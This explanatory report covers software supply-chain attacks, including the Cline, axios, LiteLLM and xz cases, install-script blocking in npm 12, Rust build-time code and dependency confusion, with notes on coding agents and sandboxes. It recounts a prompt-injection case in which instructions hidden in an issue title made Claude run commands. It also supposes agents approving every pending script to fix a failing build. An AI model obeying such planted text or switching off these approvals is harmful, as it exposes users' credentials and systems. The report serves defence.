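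The compromise of Cline, an AI coding assistant, did less harm. On 17 February 2026 somebody used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool. As The Hacker News reported, the manifest had one new entry, a `postinstall` script:

```
npm install -g openclaw@latest
```

OpenClaw is a legitimate autonomous agent that runs on the user's own machine. The release had about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline's maintainers replaced it. Henrik Plate, a researcher at Endor Labs, judged the impact low because the install did not start OpenClaw's background service. Even so, users who approved a command to install Cline also got OpenClaw, in whatever version was newest at that moment, along with everything it depended on.

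An AI agent may also have helped the attacker get in. Cline's repository used Claude to sort incoming issue reports. Security researcher Adnan Khan had found that instructions hidden in an issue's title could make Claude run commands there, and that an attacker could use this access to reach the publishing tokens. The Hacker News reports that the attacker did what Khan had described.

The attackers who compromised axios, a library for sending web requests, hid the malicious code in a dependency rather than in axios itself. Axios is downloaded 101 million times a week (Willison, *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, 2026), and 174,000 packages depend on it (Datadog Security Labs, *Compromised axios npm package delivers cross-platform RAT*, 2026). According to the lead maintainer's post mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on the oss-security mailing list,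 the attackers posed as the founder of a real company and invited him to a convincing Slack workspace, then to a video meeting. There he saw a message that something on his system was out of date. The update he installed was a remote access trojan, a program that lets somebody else control the computer.

The attackers used his account to publish axios 1.14.1 at 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026. Veracode's *Breaking Down the Axios Supply Chain Attack* finds that all 85 source files were identical to those in the previous release, so reviewing axios's own code would not have revealed the attack. The only change was one line in the manifest, which added a dependency called `plain-crypto-js`. That package's install script downloaded another remote access trojan and ran it.

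The trojan's installer also removed its traces. Anyone who later inspected the `plain-crypto-js` folder would have found a clean manifest with no install script, according to United Nations University. Outside observers detected the attack about 40 minutes after the first release, and the attackers used the maintainer's account to delete users' warnings. npm removed the malicious axios versions at 03:15 UTC, nearly three hours after the first release.

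### LiteLLM and the startup file

A week before the axios attack, a similar theft happened in Python without any install script. LiteLLM is a library that lets a program call language models from many vendors. On 24 March 2026 attackers uploaded two malicious versions to PyPI, where they stayed available for about 40 minutes, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). LiteLLM's developers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner used in the library's build process.

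The two versions differed in when their code ran. In 1.82.7 the attackers put it in a module for LiteLLM's proxy server, so it ran only when a program imported that module. In 1.82.8 they added a startup file, `litellm_init.pth`, and users did not need to import anything (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*). The next Python program to start in the environment where it was installed ran the code, whatever the program's purpose. The code collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and shell history, encrypted them, and sent them to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's.

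A mistake in the attackers' startup file exposed the theft. The file launched a second Python process, which read the same file and launched another, and so on until the machine crashed. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reports that the company's staff ran into the problem without having asked for that version of LiteLLM, which was installed as a transitive dependency of a plugin running inside the Cursor editor.

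### The change in npm 12

npm was late to block install scripts. pnpm, a rival package manager that uses the same registry, stopped running dependencies' scripts by default in version 10.0.0, which Robert dates to 7 January 2025. Its users were safe from the Nx script unless they had approved it. Some other ecosystems never had the problem. Composer, the PHP package manager, runs only the project's own scripts, and Go's `go get` runs none.

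npm had long offered a switch called `--ignore-scripts`, but it was not enough for several reasons. Users had to turn it on, and Robert has almost never seen it turned on in production. It also made no exceptions, so a project that needed one library to compile itself could not simply leave the switch on.

A Git dependency could also include a settings file that made npm run another program in place of Git. npm ran that program itself, not as an install script, so the switch that blocks install scripts didn't stop it. npm 11.10.0 added the option `--allow-git` to let users block Git dependencies (GitHub, *npm bulk trusted publishing config and script security now generally available*), but still allowed all of them by default.

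npm 12 came out on 8 July 2026, as Gooding (2026) reported in *npm v12 Ships With Install Scripts Off by Default*. It changed three defaults:

| Setting | Default in npm 12 | What npm refuses |
|---|---|---|
| `allowScripts` | off | Dependencies' install scripts, automatic `node-gyp` builds, and `prepare` scripts from Git, file and link dependencies |
| `--allow-git` | `none` | Any dependency, direct or transitive, that comes from a Git repository |
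| `--allow-remote` | `none` | Any dependency, direct or transitive, that comes from a web address |

The last rule matters because the owner of a web address can replace the archive stored there, and npm cannot withdraw the replacement as it withdrew the malicious axios releases. GitHub did not change the settings for local files and folders.

When npm 12 skips a script, it finishes the install and lists the affected packages. The user can review them and run `npm approve-scripts` or `npm deny-scripts`, which record the decisions in the project's `package.json`. GitHub recommends committing that file so colleagues and build servers follow the same list. Installing a tool for the whole machine with `npm install -g` uses no project file, so the user has to name the permitted packages in an option or a personal setting. A user who installed Cline 2.3.0 that way under npm 12's defaults would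 not have received OpenClaw.

Checkmarx's *npm v12 Lifecycle Script Limits* raises two concerns about the list. Developers who see many warnings may start approving everything, which `npm approve-scripts --all` makes easy. An attacker may also compromise a package that a project has already approved. npm's defaults partly address the second concern. According to npm, an approval normally covers only the installed version, so a malicious new release would need a new approval. A denial covers every version and remains in effect after a later `--all`. But users can choose approvals without a version number, and the option `--dangerously-allow-all-scripts` overrides denials.

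Agents make both doubts more serious. If an agent's build fails because npm skipped a compilation step, an obvious fix is to approve every pending script. Checkmarx recommends the setting `strict-allow-scripts`, which makes an install fail if it includes unreviewed scripts, but an agent that can edit the project's files can also edit the list of approved scripts. In a freshly cloned project, the project's author wrote that list. A malicious author can therefore approve a malicious dependency in advance, and the person who cloned the project will see no warning about it.

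### Attacks after the change

Six days after the release of npm 12, attackers published five malicious versions of packages from AsyncAPI, a project for describing message-based services, within about 90 minutes. Microsoft found that none of the packages had an install script. The attackers had put a loader in one source file of each package, which ran as soon as a program imported that file. The loader started a hidden Node.js process, which downloaded a larger program that let the attackers control the machine remotely. That program also contained code for stealing credentials and spreading to other packages, but the attackers had left this code switched off.

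Microsoft warns that `--ignore-scripts` does not protect against this attack, and neither do npm 12's new defaults. The attackers had taken over an account that could trigger the project's own release process, so the packages came from the registry in the ordinary way, with valid signed statements of where they were built. The first download that Microsoft observed of the most widely used version came 19 minutes after publication.

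The malware in a package called `indexed-btree` started only when a program called the package's `set()` method to store an item, not when the package was imported. The package imitated `sorted-btree`, a library for keeping data in order, so normal use triggered the hidden loader. After running, the loader deleted its files and removed the trigger from the package's code. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026) reports millions of downloads and estimated takings of 109 ETH, about €231,000. Download counts include automated fetches, so they don't show how many people ran the package.

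The article interprets the package as a response to npm 12. The dates are consistent with this, since the attacker first uploaded it on 18 June, the month GitHub announced the change. But LiteLLM 1.82.7 had already relied on an import in March, so attackers knew the method before the npm change gave them a reason to prefer it.

Install scripts also remained useful to attackers. On 4 August, four weeks after the release of npm 12, malicious versions of `keyv`, `flat-cache` and related packages appeared with a `preinstall` script that stole credentials. Raj (2026), in *NPM Malware Compromises keyv and cacheable with 500M+ Weekly Downloads*, counted 1,136 malicious versions of 384 packages on the first day. Raj thinks most of the later ones were published with tokens stolen from build servers that had installed a poisoned package. If so, many build servers were still running dependencies' scripts.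 The new default in npm does not protect machines with an older version.

| Compromised package | What started the malicious code | Does blocking install scripts stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nx (August 2025) | Install script | Yes |
| Cline 2.3.0 (February 2026) | Install script | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 (March 2026) | Import | No |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8 (March 2026) | Any start of Python | No |
| axios (March 2026) | Install script of a new dependency | Yes |
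| AsyncAPI (July 2026) | Import | No |
| `keyv` and others (August 2026) | Install script | Yes |
| `indexed-btree` (June to September 2026) | Call to `set()` | No |

### Where the block helps

Blocking install scripts fully protects a machine that installs a malicious package but never runs its code. Machines often install packages they never run, because projects include many packages that a given task does not need. For example, `flat-cache` is usually installed as a dependency of ESLint, a tool that checks code for mistakes. A server that installs all of a project's dependencies but only starts the application may never import `flat-cache`. With install scripts enabled, the malicious version would still have stolen that server's credentials.

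Blocking install scripts would have stopped the axios attack. Axios's source files were unchanged, so none of them imported `plain-crypto-js`, and only the install script would have run its code. To get around the block, the attackers would have had to change axios itself, a change that anyone could have found by comparing the new release with the old one.

For packages that a program does import, the block delays the malicious code, which gives scanners time to examine the files and registries time to remove them. In the axios case, a machine that installed the package at 00:30 and first ran code from it the next morning could have received a warning in between. The block also preserves evidence, because an install script that never runs can't rewrite its own manifest. But some packages remain hard to catch even with more time. OSV's *MAL-2026-6193* (2026) describes `ordered-btree`, another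 imitation of `sorted-btree`, whose payload starts only when a program calls `set()` with 100 as the first value. A scanner that imports the package in a test environment and calls `set()` with other values would record nothing suspicious.

Moving malware from an install script to a module also changes which machines it can reach. Install scripts run on developers' laptops and build servers, where malware can find publishing tokens. Modules also run wherever the application runs, including production services that may hold customer data and database passwords that never reach a laptop. Microsoft lists production services among the systems that the AsyncAPI attack affected.

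An agent gains less than a person does from the delay between install and import. In the setup task that Bagmar and Saraf gave their agents, the import came right after the install, so a loader like AsyncAPI's would have run almost at once. A harness could install packages with scripts off, pause for a scan or a waiting period for new releases, and only then let the agent import anything.

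## What code runs while a program is being compiled?

A harness that blocks install scripts can keep a JavaScript package's code from running until something imports it. Compiled languages add a step between installation and use, in which a compiler turns source text into a program. The tools that manage this step often run code from the project and its dependencies to find out what to compile and how.

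Rust is the clearest example. When `cargo build` compiles Rust packages, called crates, it runs their build scripts and procedural macros with the permissions of the user who ran the command. Cargo runs no code from crates while downloading them, according to *Supply Chain Insecurity* (2026).

### Build scripts and procedural macros

A build script is a file named `build.rs` in a crate's folder. Cargo compiles it into a separate program and runs that program before compiling the rest of the crate. This harmless one reads an environment variable:

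```
fn main() {
    let user = std::env::var("USER").unwrap_or_default();
    println!("cargo:warning=Building as {user}");
}
```

Cargo shows the warning if the crate is the user's own. It hides warnings from downloaded crates unless the build fails, so a dependency could read the same variable, or one containing an access token, without the user noticing.

A procedural macro is a function that takes a piece of source code and returns new source code for the compiler to use in its place. This one opens a file:

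```
#[proc_macro]
pub fn license_length(_input: TokenStream) -> TokenStream {
    let text = std::fs::read_to_string("LICENSE").unwrap_or_default();
    text.len().to_string().parse().unwrap()
}
```

When a Rust programmer writes `license_length!()`, the compiler runs the macro's function and replaces the call with a number, so the finished program contains only the number. The Rust Blog's *gsoc 2024 results* (2024) explains that the compiler loads such macros into its own process as native code, so they can read any file and use the network. The Rust Project's *Procedural Macros*, a chapter of the language reference, states that they raise the same security concerns as build scripts.

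Legitimate crates use build scripts mainly to work with code in other languages. The Rust Project's *Build Script Examples* lists tools that compile C and C++, find libraries already on the system, generate Rust declarations for C libraries, and adapt a crate to the compiler's version. Most macros need no such access, since they only transform text. The macros in sqlx, a database library, are an exception because they can check a program's queries against a live database during compilation.

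In May 2025, Lib.rs, a catalogue of Rust crates, listed 16,746 crates that used at build time `rustc_version`, a helper for detecting the compiler's version. Only 535 of them depended on it directly. The total is a lower bound on the number of crates whose compilation can run a build script, because `rustc_version` is only one of several helpers that build scripts use.

### Checking or viewing a project

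`cargo check` runs macros and build scripts, although it sounds like a read-only command. It looks for errors without producing a program, but Cargo can't check code that a macro or build script hasn't written yet. An agent may run this command after every edit.

Opening the project in an editor can have the same effect. Editors get their error messages from a language server, a background program that analyses the code. The usual one for Rust, rust-analyzer, runs macros and build scripts by default, and its developers assume that all code is trusted, according to rust-analyzer's *Security*. A programmer demonstrated this with a macro that read and deleted a dummy private key as soon as somebody opened the project in VS Code. The rust-analyzer team replied that this was by design.

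A project can make rust-analyzer run an arbitrary program in place of the compiler by naming it in `.cargo/config` or `rust-toolchain.toml`. A reviewer who reads only `build.rs` and the macros would miss this.

JetBrains' *Evaluating Build Scripts in the IntelliJ Rust Plugin* (2022) explains why its editor plugin had to run build scripts too. Build scripts can contain arbitrary code, so static analysis can't determine what instructions they will pass to Cargo. JetBrains' Rust editor, RustRover, now asks users whether they trust a project before opening it for the first time.

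### The arrayref attack

On 20 August 2026 attackers published a malicious version of arrayref, a small crate that the cloud security company Wiz finds in three quarters of the environments that contain Rust. McCarthy and Read (2026), in *Rust Supply Chain Attack on arrayref*, point out that this version, 0.3.10, added the first dependency in the crate's ten-year history. The dependency, `proc-macro1`, imitated the name of the popular `proc-macro2`. Its build script downloaded and ran a program from the attackers' server. Likhith (2026), in *Rust Supply-Chain Attack*, found that arrayref itself contained no malicious line.

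Goregaokar (2026), writing for Rust's security team in *Supply chain attack on arrayref*, says the attackers had probably compromised the maintainer's computer or credentials. They also "yanked" recent genuine versions, which stops Cargo from choosing them for new projects. The team deleted the malicious version after 86 minutes.

RustSec's *arrayref 0.3.10 was removed from crates.io due to a malicious dependency* (2026) reports that the release had 2,285 downloads, less than 10% of arrayref's traffic, because most users had an older version in their lockfiles. An agent building a project without a lockfile had no such protection. A warning after the build would have come too late. In some of Bagmar and Saraf's Cargo tests, the agent flagged a malicious crate only after its build script had run.

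### Go's rule against running code

Go, by contrast, has an explicit security goal that neither fetching nor building code should let that code execute, even if it is malicious (Valsorda, 2022, *How Go Mitigates Supply Chain Attacks*). Go has no equivalent of `build.rs`. Package authors who need generated code normally generate it themselves and publish the result.

Like npm's block on install scripts, the rule often only delays an attack, as Valsorda admits. Any package in the program can define an `init` function, which runs at startup. The rule helps most with code that never becomes part of the program. For example, a dependency that only the Windows version uses can't harm somebody who builds and runs the program on a Mac.

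The rule also depends on the other programs Go starts. Go can fetch code with version-control tools such as Git, which Valsorda says expose a large attack surface, so by default it downloads packages through a Google mirror that runs those tools in a sandbox.

The C compiler is another weak point, because Go packages can include C code and pass options to the compiler. In 2018 Go's developers fixed a flaw, CVE-2018-6574, that let a package tell the compiler to load a plugin, so `go get` could run an attacker's code. In 2023 they fixed CVE-2023-29404, which let a package get forbidden linker options past Go's checks. Go's developers treat it as a bug if a package can run its own code during a build, whereas Rust supports this as a feature.

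### Configure scripts and Makefiles

C projects have run code during builds for decades. A user typically runs `./configure`, a script that inspects the system and writes a Makefile, and then `make`, which runs the commands in the Makefile. A tool called autoconf usually generates the configure script from macros written in the m4 language.

A build can involve several layers of code that generate other code. *Build Code is Still Code* (Pappas and Gazzillo, 2026) puts the Linux kernel's build system at over 200,000 lines. The paper argues that developers check build code less rigorously than the program itself, even though build code determines what goes into the program.

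### The xz backdoor

XZ Utils is a set of compression tools for Linux. Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages used it, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). A single developer ran the project until someone using the name Jia Tan gained enough trust to publish releases.

The attacker targeted sshd, the OpenSSH server program that lets people log in to a machine remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use xz's library, liblzma. But Debian and several other distributions had modified sshd to report its status to systemd, the program that starts Linux services, using systemd's library, which loaded liblzma.

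In February 2024 Jia Tan added two compressed files to the public repository, supposedly to test how xz handles damaged and large archives. They contained the backdoor and the scripts to unpack it. The repository's build instructions didn't use them.

On 24 February Jia Tan released xz 5.6.0. GitHub automatically makes source archives of each release from the repository, but xz's releases also included four signed archives uploaded by hand. *On the critical path to implant backdoors* (2024) reports that the uploaded archives contained an m4 file, `build-to-host.m4`, that was not in the repository. Jia Tan had listed it in `.gitignore`, which tells Git which files to leave out. Linux distributions built their packages from the uploaded archives.

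The build then assembled the backdoor in four steps:

1. The m4 file put extra commands into the configure script. They read the "damaged" test file, swapped some of its byte values to turn it back into a valid archive, and unpacked a shell script from it.
2. That script cut pieces out of the "large" test file and decoded them into another script.
3. The new script checked that it was running on 64-bit Intel or AMD Linux, with the GCC compiler and the GNU linker, as part of a Debian or RPM package build. If so, it changed the Makefile for liblzma.
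4. When `make` ran, the changed Makefile extracted ready-made machine code from the test file, and the linker built it into liblzma.

When sshd started, the code in liblzma redirected the function that sshd uses to check a login key. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) explains that the attacker could then make sshd run commands without having to log in.

Andres Freund, a software engineer, found the backdoor after noticing that logins on his Debian machines used too much processor time. Freund (2024) reported on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, that a failed login took 0.8 seconds with the affected library and 0.3 seconds without it. Memory-checking tools had also reported errors, which Jia Tan had tried to remove in version 5.6.1. By then, the affected releases had mostly reached pre-release versions of Linux distributions.

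### Reading the repository instead of the release

The commands that started the xz attack were in the release files but not in the repository's text. Reading the repository would not have revealed them, and building from it would have produced a copy without the backdoor. Checking the release signatures didn't help, because the attacker was authorised to make releases. Reviewers should read the files that the build will use, or build from the repository they reviewed.

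Comparing a release archive with its repository takes work because the archive normally contains files that the repository lacks, such as the generated configure script. The attacker took advantage of this. A distribution can avoid the problem by generating those files itself.

In recent npm and PyPI attacks, the published package also differed from the reviewed source because attackers had either tampered with the build or used stolen credentials to upload a package, according to *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (2026).

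Go fetches packages from their repositories, so authors don't have to upload them separately, but its mirror keeps copies. In 2021 an attacker got the mirror to store a malicious imitation of a database package called BoltDB, then moved the version label on GitHub to clean code. Anyone reading the repository saw harmless code, while `go get` delivered the malicious copy from the mirror. The security company Socket reported this only in February 2025.

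Pappas and Gazzillo checked the build's behaviour instead. Their tool, Foreman, is 177 lines of Python. It runs each phase of a build, records which files the phase reads, and compares them with a list of forbidden files. When they forbade xz's compile phase from reading test files, Foreman flagged exactly the two files that held the backdoor. But they wrote that rule knowing how the attack worked. Forbidding the configure phase from reading test files would have caused dozens of false alarms, because xz's configure phase legitimately reads them. Foreman also reports a violation only after the phase has run.

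### Attempts to contain compile-time code

Rust's developers have discussed restricting compile-time code since at least 2018, when ishitatsuyuki's *Sandbox/jail build scripts* requested a sandbox in Cargo. A developer wrote in *Separating fetching from building for better security* (2026) that a solution "is not imminent".

Macros look easier to contain, because most need no access to the system. They could be compiled to WebAssembly, a program format that runs in isolation and can use only what its host provides. In 2024 Apurva Mishra, a Google Summer of Code contributor, built a prototype that loaded WebAssembly code into the compiler, but it did not run real macros.

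Build scripts are harder to sandbox because they need to start other programs. The Rust Project's *Explore sandboxed build scripts* set out a 2024 plan by Cargo maintainer Weihang Lo. Its most important rule was to block file access, network access and new processes unless the user allowed them. The plan also required crates that wrap C libraries to build inside the sandbox.

Lo's prototype ran build scripts in a version of WebAssembly that can't start other programs, so the scripts couldn't call a C compiler or look up system libraries. He reported in the project's public log, which nikomatsakis (2024) opened, that the Cargo team would not continue the project as a goal for the first half of 2025.

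Lo listed some alternatives. The system-deps crate lets authors declare the system libraries they need, which could allow many crates to drop their build scripts. Cackle mainly inspects compiled code to find which crates use sensitive functions, such as those for networking, and compares the result with a list of permissions. It can also run build scripts in a Linux sandbox. Another tool, build-wrap, sandboxes build scripts the same way, but had only 11,400 downloads by October 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms' *crates.io "build-scripts" keyword*.

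Cargo also has no equivalent of npm 12's default block. opeik (2024) requested an allowlist in *Build script allowlist mode*, three days after Freund's report. In *Build Security* (2026), an April forum discussion, a developer described early work on one. Rust's developers have accepted sandboxing in principle, and an experimental setting, `host.runner`, lets users run build scripts inside a sandbox of their choice.

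Some participants doubted that sandboxing only the build is worth the effort, since developers usually run the code seconds later. Others replied that the rules for builds are simple (no network, and write access only to the output folder) and that people need a safe way to open code in an editor before deciding whether to run it. An agent's harness would have to sandbox the tests too, because `cargo test` builds and runs them in one command.

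A harness can already separate the download from the build by allowing network access for `cargo fetch`, which only downloads crates, and then running `cargo build --offline` in a sandbox without a network. The `--offline` option restricts only Cargo itself, so the sandbox has to block network access for the build scripts. This would have stopped `proc-macro1` from downloading its program, but not the xz backdoor, whose code was already in the archive.

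## How does a package name lead to the wrong package, and what do restricted registries prevent?

Separating the download from the build helps only if the package manager downloads the package the user meant. A command or manifest usually gives just a name, which the package manager must turn into a file on some server. *PEP 708*, a proposed Python standard (Stufft, 2023), describes this as turning an abstract name such as `spam` into a concrete one such as `pypi.org:spam`. Nothing keeps package names unique across registries the way the domain system does for web addresses, so two registries can hold unrelated packages called `spam`.

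The package manager chooses which registries to query, collects the releases they offer under the name, drops those that don't fit the machine or the requested version range, and normally takes the newest of the rest. Public registries such as npm and PyPI give an unclaimed name to whoever registers it first, so an attacker can register a name that people will request by mistake, or one that so far exists only on a private registry.

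### Near-miss names

Typosquatting is registering a misspelling of a popular package's name, such as `requets` for the Python library `requests`. `pip install requets` then succeeds without a warning because the index holds a package with that name. The attacker can include a working copy of the real library so that the victim's program runs as expected.

The makers of a popular package can't register every misspelling of its name. PyPI ignores capital letters and treats hyphens, underscores and dots as the same character, which leaves 37 characters (26 letters, ten digits and a separator). For the eight letters of `requests`, dropping one gives 8 variants, swapping two neighbours 7, replacing one 8 × 36 = 288, and inserting one 8 × 36 + 37 = 325. Four of these would start or end with a separator, which PyPI doesn't permit, so 624 names are one typing error away from `requests`.

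Separator confusion is a narrower case, in which the user remembers the words of a name but not how the author joined them. In 2017 somebody published `crossenv` on npm, imitating the popular `cross-env`, and used it to send victims' environment variables to a server. Later that year npm began refusing new names that differ from an existing one only in punctuation. PyPI has a similar check, which also treats some lookalike characters as equal, such as the letter "o" and zero. Both checks compare a new name only with names on the same registry, and npm exempts names that carry an account's prefix. Neither check catches a plausible name with a different word, such as `indexed-btree`, which imitated `sorted-btree`.

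Agents seldom mistype package names, but they do guess them. If a program fails because there is no module named `yaml`, an agent may guess `pip install yaml`, although the library's name on PyPI is PyYAML. Language models also sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can register those too. A careful reviewer may notice a wrong name in the visible command, but not one that appears only in a manifest.

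### When the name is right

Dependency confusion can happen even when the package name is correct. Suppose a company called Acme publishes `acme-auth` 1.4.2 on its own Python index. Its developers also need public packages, so their pip settings use `--extra-index-url` to search Acme's index as well as PyPI. An attacker learns the internal name, perhaps from a manifest that Acme published by accident, and uploads `acme-auth` 99.0.0 to PyPI.

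According to pip's *Finding and choosing files (index and PackageFinder)*, pip gathers candidates from the main index and all extra ones, filters them, and sorts what remains to find the best. Which index a file came from plays no part in the choice:

```
requested:       acme-auth
Acme's index:    1.4.2
PyPI:            99.0.0
pip compares:    1.4.2 and 99.0.0
pip installs:    99.0.0, from PyPI
```

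Asking for `acme-auth<2` rules out version 99.0.0, but the attacker can upload 1.99.0 as well.

uv works through the indexes in order. Astral's *Package indexes* explains that uv stops at the first index that has the name and considers only the versions there, and that PyPI comes last by default. The same request then ends differently:

```
requested:       acme-auth
Acme's index:    1.4.2 (name found, search ends)
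PyPI:            not asked
uv installs:     1.4.2, from Acme's index
```

Users can switch uv to pip's behaviour, but the option's name, `unsafe-best-match`, discourages it.

The npm client queries only one registry for each package, which is the default registry unless a setting specifies another. It therefore never compares Acme's version with the public one. But if the setting is missing, for example on a new laptop or in an agent's temporary container, the request for Acme's package goes to the public registry. A company's registry server can also combine the two sources itself, by looking names up on the public registry and passing on the highest version.

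| Tool | Where it looks for one name | How the public `acme-auth` gets in |
|---|---|---|
| pip | All configured indexes together | With a higher version number that fits the request |
| uv | One index after another, PyPI last | If the internal index reports that it doesn't have the package |
| npm | One registry | If nothing directs the name to the internal registry, or that server merges in public packages |

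uv has two gaps that matter for agents. It stops searching if an index refuses access, but when an index answers that a package was "not found", uv always goes on to the next one. Some private servers give that answer to anyone who hasn't logged in, to avoid revealing what they hold. GitLab, a code-hosting service, can even forward such a request to PyPI, according to Astral, so uv receives the public package as if it came from the company. The setting `authenticate = "always"` makes uv log in first. An agent working without the company's credentials would then get an error and no package.

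Because uv gives extra indexes priority over PyPI, the author of a cloned project can list an index in the project's settings and serve a malicious `requests` from it. With pip, the malicious copy would need a higher version number than the one on PyPI.

### Nine years of warnings and attacks

Gebauer (2017), in *The sad and insecure state of commercial private package indexes*, complained that two companies selling private Python indexes told customers to use `--extra-index-url`. A vulnerability report about the option followed in 2018. According to the vulnerability database Safety, the option's behaviour has been described as intended, with users responsible for using it securely, and pip 21.1 added a warning.

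The problem became widely known in February 2021, when the security researcher Alex Birsan described how he had run code inside 35 companies, including Apple, Microsoft, PayPal and Tesla. He had uploaded packages to public registries under the names of the companies' internal packages, with higher version numbers, as Packagist's *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer* explains. He earned $130,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reports of security flaws, according to Malwarebytes' *Researcher’s audacious hack demonstrates new type of supply-chain attack* (2021). The method worked against npm, PyPI and RubyGems, the registry for the Ruby language.

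PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, had the same weakness in its daily test builds. Users installed these builds from PyTorch's own index combined with PyPI, and the builds depended on a package called `torchtriton`. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI until someone did in December 2022. Anyone who installed the Linux test build with pip between 25 and 30 December received that person's package, and PyTorch (2022) asked them all to uninstall it. Their commands had named the right library and didn't mention `torchtriton`.

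The package contained a program that ran on import, so blocking code at installation would not have stopped it. The program collected environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder. Wiz's *pytorch nightly torchtriton dependency compromise* (2022) reports that the uploader denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. PyTorch renamed the dependency and registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI, which is the easiest way to protect a single name.

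PyTorch said in its statement that PyPI takes precedence over other indexes. Pip's documentation doesn't describe such a ranking, so pip more likely chose the copy on PyPI because it had a higher version number.

Microsoft (2026) reported in May that two accounts had published 33 malicious packages on npm within 16 minutes on 28 May, and that a third account had added 12 more the next day. Microsoft attributes all three accounts to one person. The packages imitated the internal names of several organisations, using nine prefixes, such as `@payments-widget`, that match those used inside companies. Most had the version number 100.100.100, but seven had 3.5.22, which looks like an ordinary release and fits inside more version ranges. The manifests linked to invented company addresses for documentation and bug reports to make the packages look internal.

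Each package had a `postinstall` script that downloaded a second program, which reported on the machine it ran on. The script stopped if it found signs of a build server, where monitoring is more likely. Microsoft interprets this as reconnaissance for later attacks on chosen victims. The attacker had held one of the names since April 2024, when the same account published it as a test for bug bounties.

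### Why pip still merges its indexes

Merging is useful when every index is equally trustworthy. Some indexes mirror PyPI and others hold extra builds of the same packages for unusual hardware, so a user wants the best file from any of them. Sarahan (2024), in *PEP 766*, calls pip's behaviour version priority and uv's index priority, and notes that only index priority lets users rank indexes by trust. He wants tools to document which one they use, without making either the standard.

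Stufft proposed keeping the merge but making it conditional. An index could declare that its package is the same project as one elsewhere, and pip would stop with an error if a name appeared on two indexes without such a declaration. PyPI added the feature in 2024, but pip and uv never used it. A PyPI administrator counted 880 declarations, of which 813 pointed to the project's source code and only 13 to another index. Paul Moore, who had the final say on the plan, rejected it in 2026 for lack of adoption, in a forum thread he had started with a *Proposal* to drop it. Moore expected index priority to do better, since each tool can adopt it alone, and said it was planned for pip. Another participant objected that index priority relies on every affected user to configure the indexes correctly, whereas Stufft's plan could have protected people who had never heard of the problem.

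That objection is strong for agents, because they often work in fresh environments that nobody has configured. Index priority hadn't arrived by the middle of the year. PyPA's *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 doesn't list it among the release's highlights.

### Restrictions and what gets past them

The weakest useful restriction ties a group of names to one registry. In npm the group is a scope, a prefix that belongs to one account on a registry, as in `@acme/auth`. A line in npm's settings file `.npmrc` sends every request for the scope to the company's server:

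```
@acme:registry=https://npm.acme.example/
```

npm doesn't fall back to the public registry if the package is missing there. Microsoft recommends this for the nine prefixes in its report. uv and Pipenv's *Package Indexes*, the documentation of another Python tool, describe the equivalent for single packages, and Pipenv gave up unrestricted extra indexes for this reason.

A scope tied to a registry protects only the names inside it, and only on machines that have the setting. It doesn't protect against misspelt public packages or hijacked ones like axios. A project's own `.npmrc` takes precedence over the user's, so a stranger's project can redirect the scope to another registry. Also registering `@acme` on the public registry costs little, and a machine without the setting then gets an error instead of an attacker's package.

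A company proxy is a server that holds internal packages, fetches public ones on request, and serves as the only registry for developers' tools. For pip, this means using `--index-url` to replace PyPI instead of adding another index alongside it. CNCF's *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise* lists this change among the responses to Birsan's work. In the forum thread *Dependency notation including the index URL*, a developer whose company had used such a proxy for more than five years recalled finding out late that a public project had taken one of the company's private package names. The name clash had caused no harm.

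The proxy must always choose the internal package when a public one has the same name. If it compares versions across the two, Acme's developers get 99.0.0 from their own server. Another post in the thread warns that the proxy also fails if any machine adds a second index, because pip then merges the two again. The proxy still lets public packages through, including hijacked ones and those with misspelt names. It gives the company one place to block a bad release for everyone, but if it stores copies, it can keep serving a malicious version after the public registry has deleted it. Someone also has to run the server, and Sarahan notes that some users can't set one up or change its configuration.

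An allowlist of registries works differently, because the network enforces it. The machine can connect only to the listed servers, whatever address a command, manifest or install script contains. This blocks an extra index on an attacker's server, and it would have blocked the second program in Microsoft's May case, which came from the attacker's domain. Package managers can also enforce part of this rule. npm 12 refuses dependencies from web addresses by default, and GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* describes options that also refuse local files and folders.

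The list doesn't filter individual packages, though. Anyone can publish on npm and PyPI, so allowing those two servers allows every package on them, including those with near-miss names and the public `acme-auth` 99.0.0. If the list blocks an attacker's own server, the attacker can put the whole malicious program in the package.

A list of permitted registries can make dependency confusion worse. Sarahan writes that pip warns about an index it can't reach and continues with the others. If an agent's sandbox permits PyPI but not Acme's internal index, pip finds only the attacker's `acme-auth` and installs it, whatever its version number. Sarahan recommends that tools with index priority stop with an error in this situation.

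An allowlist of packages is the strongest of these restrictions. A company can enforce it with a proxy that serves only approved names, if the network blocks every other registry. A misspelt, confused or invented name then produces an error unless somebody has approved it by mistake. A poster in the same Python thread wrote that people who want to control exactly what they install shouldn't refer to an uncurated repository on the open internet.

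A list of approved packages is hard to review properly. It has to cover transitive dependencies, of which a typical JavaScript project has hundreds, and reviewers will probably approve most of them unread. A list that approves packages by name also lets through a malicious release of an approved package. Axios, which had such a release in March 2026, would have been on nearly every list. Approving specific versions would have kept that release out, but the proxy would then also block urgent security fixes until somebody approved them.

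### Network limits in agent products

Agent products mostly offer the allowlist of registries as a network access setting. The local version of Codex keeps the network off by default. The cloud version, as OpenAI introduced it in 2025, allows internet access while setup scripts install the project's dependencies, but turns it off while the agent works unless the user has enabled it. Users who enable it can choose a preset list of common dependency sources, which includes GitHub as well as the package registries, or add other domains. They can also limit requests to the kinds that normally only read data.

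This design is weakest during setup. The setup scripts can access the user's secrets, which are removed before the agent starts, so a malicious package that runs code during installation has access to both the secrets and the internet.

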